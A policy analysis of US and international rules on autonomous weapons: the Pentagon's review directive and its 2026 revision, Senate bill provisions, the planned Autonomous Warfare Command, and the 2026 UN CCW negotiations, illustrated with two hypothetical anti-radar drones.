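The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles could matter in a mission against air defences because, unlike the one for bases and crewed platforms, it is not limited to intercepting an attack. The Pentagon could therefore argue that an unmanned aircraft is only defending itself when it fires at the radar guiding a missile towards it. An operator would still have to be able to stop the aircraft's attack, which is hard to arrange when the defender is jamming the link.

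The reviews also do not apply in every case. Formal development begins only after early design work, so an armed service can build and test a prototype that picks its own targets before any senior official has approved it. "Fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are in practice, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them. Human Rights Watch accepts that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having a process, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

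### Two aircraft under the directive

An unmanned aircraft that attacks only radars an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, so the Air Force could develop and field one without senior review. The Air Force would still have to test it realistically and have lawyers review it. Officials would also have to record, before development and again before fielding, why it is exempt.

The aircraft loses its exemption if it also has a mode in which the Air Force intends it to choose targets for itself. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Because the exemption depends on intended use, two identical aircraft could need different reviews. A commander in the field needs specific approval to switch the exempt aircraft to searching for its own targets.

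A second aircraft searches 300 square kilometres of desert for 30 minutes, looking for any radar of three listed models. A radar model is a type of target rather than a specific group of targets, so this aircraft is autonomous and needs both reviews. At the first review, officials would want to know how it avoids friendly radars and how it stops after 30 minutes if it has no radio link.

Suppose the aircraft passes both reviews, and a year later the Air Force replaces its list of radar signals with an image classifier that can also find silent launchers. The aircraft then needs both reviews again, because its software and targets differ substantially from what the officials approved. A plan to use the original version over a city would probably need them too, since the intended environment has changed. It is less clear whether monthly retraining of the classifier counts as a substantial difference.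 Repeating the reviews each time would mean two a month for one aircraft, but without them, many small changes could add up to a weapon substantially different from the one approved.

The directive sets no maximum rate of wrong attacks for either aircraft. It calls for keeping failures at "acceptable levels" and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The officials decide what is acceptable and need not publish the figure.

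### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, because AI is changing quickly. It also reversed several Biden-administration oversight requirements.

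The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished one or what it would change. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 version for public release, and keeping a revision secret would be less transparent.

There are good reasons to update the text. Just Security has urged the Pentagon to clarify what a "specific target group" is and to decide how the text applies to newer planning software. A program that proposes attacks to a commander may not be a weapon system, but it can strongly influence what the weapons attack. Yearly reviews also make sense for software that changes every few months.

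Critics are more worried about the purpose of the revision. Senator Gallego objected in part to the memorandum's language about "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter of 12 June, published by his office, he asked Hegseth six questions and requested answers within two weeks. One was whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons stationed on their territory or passing through it. This matters directly for missions against air defences because the aircraft may take off from an ally's base or cross an ally's airspace. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office senators had questioned about LUCAS in March, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

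### Limits set by Congress or by suppliers

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the review process into law, so that only Congress could change it. This would probably also protect the process from the board that Hegseth's January strategy set up, because that board can waive only requirements not fixed by law.

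The draft would also define human judgement more closely, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, include a fail-safe that enables manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would help with two problems from earlier wars by letting investigators reconstruct what the software had detected and letting testers learn from mistakes that harmed nobody.

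Taken literally, the supervision rule would exclude a Harpy without a data link, because nobody could supervise it after launch. The rule is less clear for an aircraft that has a link but loses it to jamming. The Pentagon could argue that such an aircraft complies because it allows supervision whenever the link works, but a court or a congressional committee might disagree. The wording needs clarifying before it becomes law, because jamming is most likely where these aircraft would attack.

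The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Its Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Gillibrand had also wanted to ban its use for choosing nuclear targets, which the draft does not cover. It would also make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work against an enemy that adapts, although the Pentagon proposed that same year to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The draft has no legal force until both houses pass it and the president signs it.

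Companies that supply the software can also refuse uses that the directive allows. In February the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute over Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons, among other issues. A supplier's refusal covers only its own products, and the Pentagon may be able to buy a similar model elsewhere.

Such a refusal also depends on how the company defines "fully autonomous". The aircraft that searches the desert for three models of radar is autonomous under the directive, even though a commander has set its area, time and targets. A company that used the term only for weapons on which humans set no limits might still supply software for this aircraft. Just Security argues that loose definitions prevent companies and the public from understanding what their own positions imply.

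### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters for unmanned and autonomous weapons. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). The reason given in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) is that the purchasing system has not kept pace with technology.

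The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin to operate by 1 October, according to an internal memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo says that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The two branches may not disagree much on this, because the Senate committee proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems in June.

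The new command could change who checks the weapon, though it would not in itself change who decides to attack a radar. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy. The directive makes the armed services and the Special Operations Command responsible for testing their autonomous weapons, having them legally reviewed and submitting them to the senior officials. Other combatant commands mainly have to use weapons as the officials approved them. If the Autonomous Warfare Command develops its own weapons, the revised directive should give it the same duties as the services, or it will be unclear who has to submit those weapons for review. The memo describes the command's mission in terms of speed, scale and "winning the cost exchange", so the command would have a strong reason to see a slow review as an obstacle.

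### The experts' report of September 2026

The CCW works by consensus, so any member state can block a decision. A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings from 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. On 4 September, the group agreed on what counts as such a weapon and adopted its report.

The agreement was in doubt until the end. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes diplomats who said most countries supported the draft, but the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. One said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing that humanitarian law already governs war, and Russia, India and Turkey shared that view. The United States formally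 asked at least six countries for support.

Delegations discussed the result the following week and said what each wanted from the review conference in November, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| State | What it wanted next | Its argument |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A new mandate for discussion | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
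| United States | Several more years of expert work and voluntary exchanges on national practice | The experts need more time on how the law applies and when to review modified weapons |
| India | More deliberation, without stigmatising new technology | States face different security conditions |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone | Rules for new technology should keep developing within the convention |
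| France | Negotiations, or another mandate if only that could win consensus | Experts still have to work out several missing points |
| Austria and Brazil | Negotiations on a protocol | The matter is urgent, and more discussion will not settle it |

Russia defended existing law and also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm done in war. The United States was more positive about the report and singled out the passages on control and human judgement as an important advance. China's statement, only a few sentences long, supported new rules in general but endorsed neither a treaty nor guidelines, leaving China free to side with either group later.

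Ukraine has a stronger military reason than most states to want weapons that can attack without a link to an operator, because Russia jams its drones every day. But Ukraine's rules reportedly forbid fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack, which makes them stricter than the American directive.

### The review conference, 16–21 November

Russia held up the first day of the conference with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

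Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Most governments at the conference held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Being open to a treaty is a weaker commitment than being ready to negotiate on a particular text, so the two counts do not show that support grew by nearly 30 states.

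Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the seven-state proposal was cut back. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its main terms in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. Some wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposed wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

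Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for new law, and relies partly on what delegates said about closed meetings. But other accounts agree with Løvold's on the result and on who opposed a stronger one. Activists blamed military powers including Russia and the United States, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Neither this report nor the accounts by Jurist and Løvold describe Israel, which makes Harpy and Harop, as an obstacle.

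The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the group has finished the draft.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the earlier one because the experts are now asked to produce the instrument itself, not just to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). However, the instrument does not have to contain any prohibitions, and Russia or the United States can block it in the expert group and again when states decide on its legal status.

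Officials and campaigners judged the outcome differently. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it, but conceded that it could be seen either positively or negatively, because the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding deal in 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

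### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about limiting these weapons will have to do so outside the convention, as states did when they negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. A group of willing governments could write clear prohibitions without a Russian or American veto.

Singapore argued against this in September, saying that many would consider a binding instrument the gold standard, but that it would hardly be effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate forums could deepen divisions between states.

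Singapore's objection is strong when applied to attacks on air defences. Few countries have the aircraft, intelligence and reason to attack a large air defence network, and several of those that do would probably stay out of such a treaty. The treaty could still affect them indirectly. An ally that had joined might refuse to let American forces launch autonomous weapons from its bases, which would seriously limit a campaign that depends on those bases. The convention's slower process could produce rules that bind the major powers, but only if they agree, and in November Russia would not agree even to the word "negotiate".

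### What the draft rules would mean for the aircraft

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December 2025, is detailed enough to apply to the two aircraft. It probably wouldn't cover the first, which attacks only radars that an operator has selected. It would cover the aircraft that searches the desert, because the draft includes weapons that pick targets within limits a person has set.

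The draft would permit the desert mission. It forbids weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also advises states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and to use these weapons only against military objects. The Air Force already meets most of this advice by limiting the mission to three radar models, 300 square kilometres and 30 minutes. It would still have to set a maximum number of attacks, which the American directive does not specifically require.

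Jamming would not rule out the mission either. The draft asks states to ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. An aircraft without a link could meet this requirement with a timer. The draft does not require a person to approve each attack, so it is much closer to the American directive than to what Bode and Watts recommend. It is also looser than the Red Cross's proposal, which would keep these weapons out of places where civilians are present. Under the draft, a launcher in a town could be a target if the attack met the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions.

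Going by what delegations said, the September report is weaker than the December draft. Brazil complained that the experts had removed the references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and that the report no longer recognises the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Panama said the report lacked practical guidance on how people should exercise judgement and control. France listed several omissions, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

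Both French points matter for this mission. Under the December draft, states should ensure that the software cannot extend the search area by itself, so if a launcher drove out of the area just before the aircraft arrived, the aircraft would have to let it go. The September report apparently contains no such limit. It also seems to leave open whether the Air Force should conduct a new legal review when it replaces the list of radar signals with an image classifier. The December draft recommended a review for any change that significantly affects targeting.

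American forces have to observe both limits anyway as long as the 2023 directive applies, so the content of the rules is a less likely explanation for Washington's resistance. It may object more to an international commitment that it could not later waive or revise on its own. The limits would matter more to states that have no comparable rules at home.

The experts also changed the central phrase from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment" in the September text. On its own, the new word order could imply that a machine may exercise the control. Greece preferred the older wording, but accepted the change in a transcribed United Nations session because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy said that humans do so "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could easily include a commander who sets the targets,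 area and time before take-off and has no contact with the aircraft afterwards, so the September text probably allows prior authorisation.
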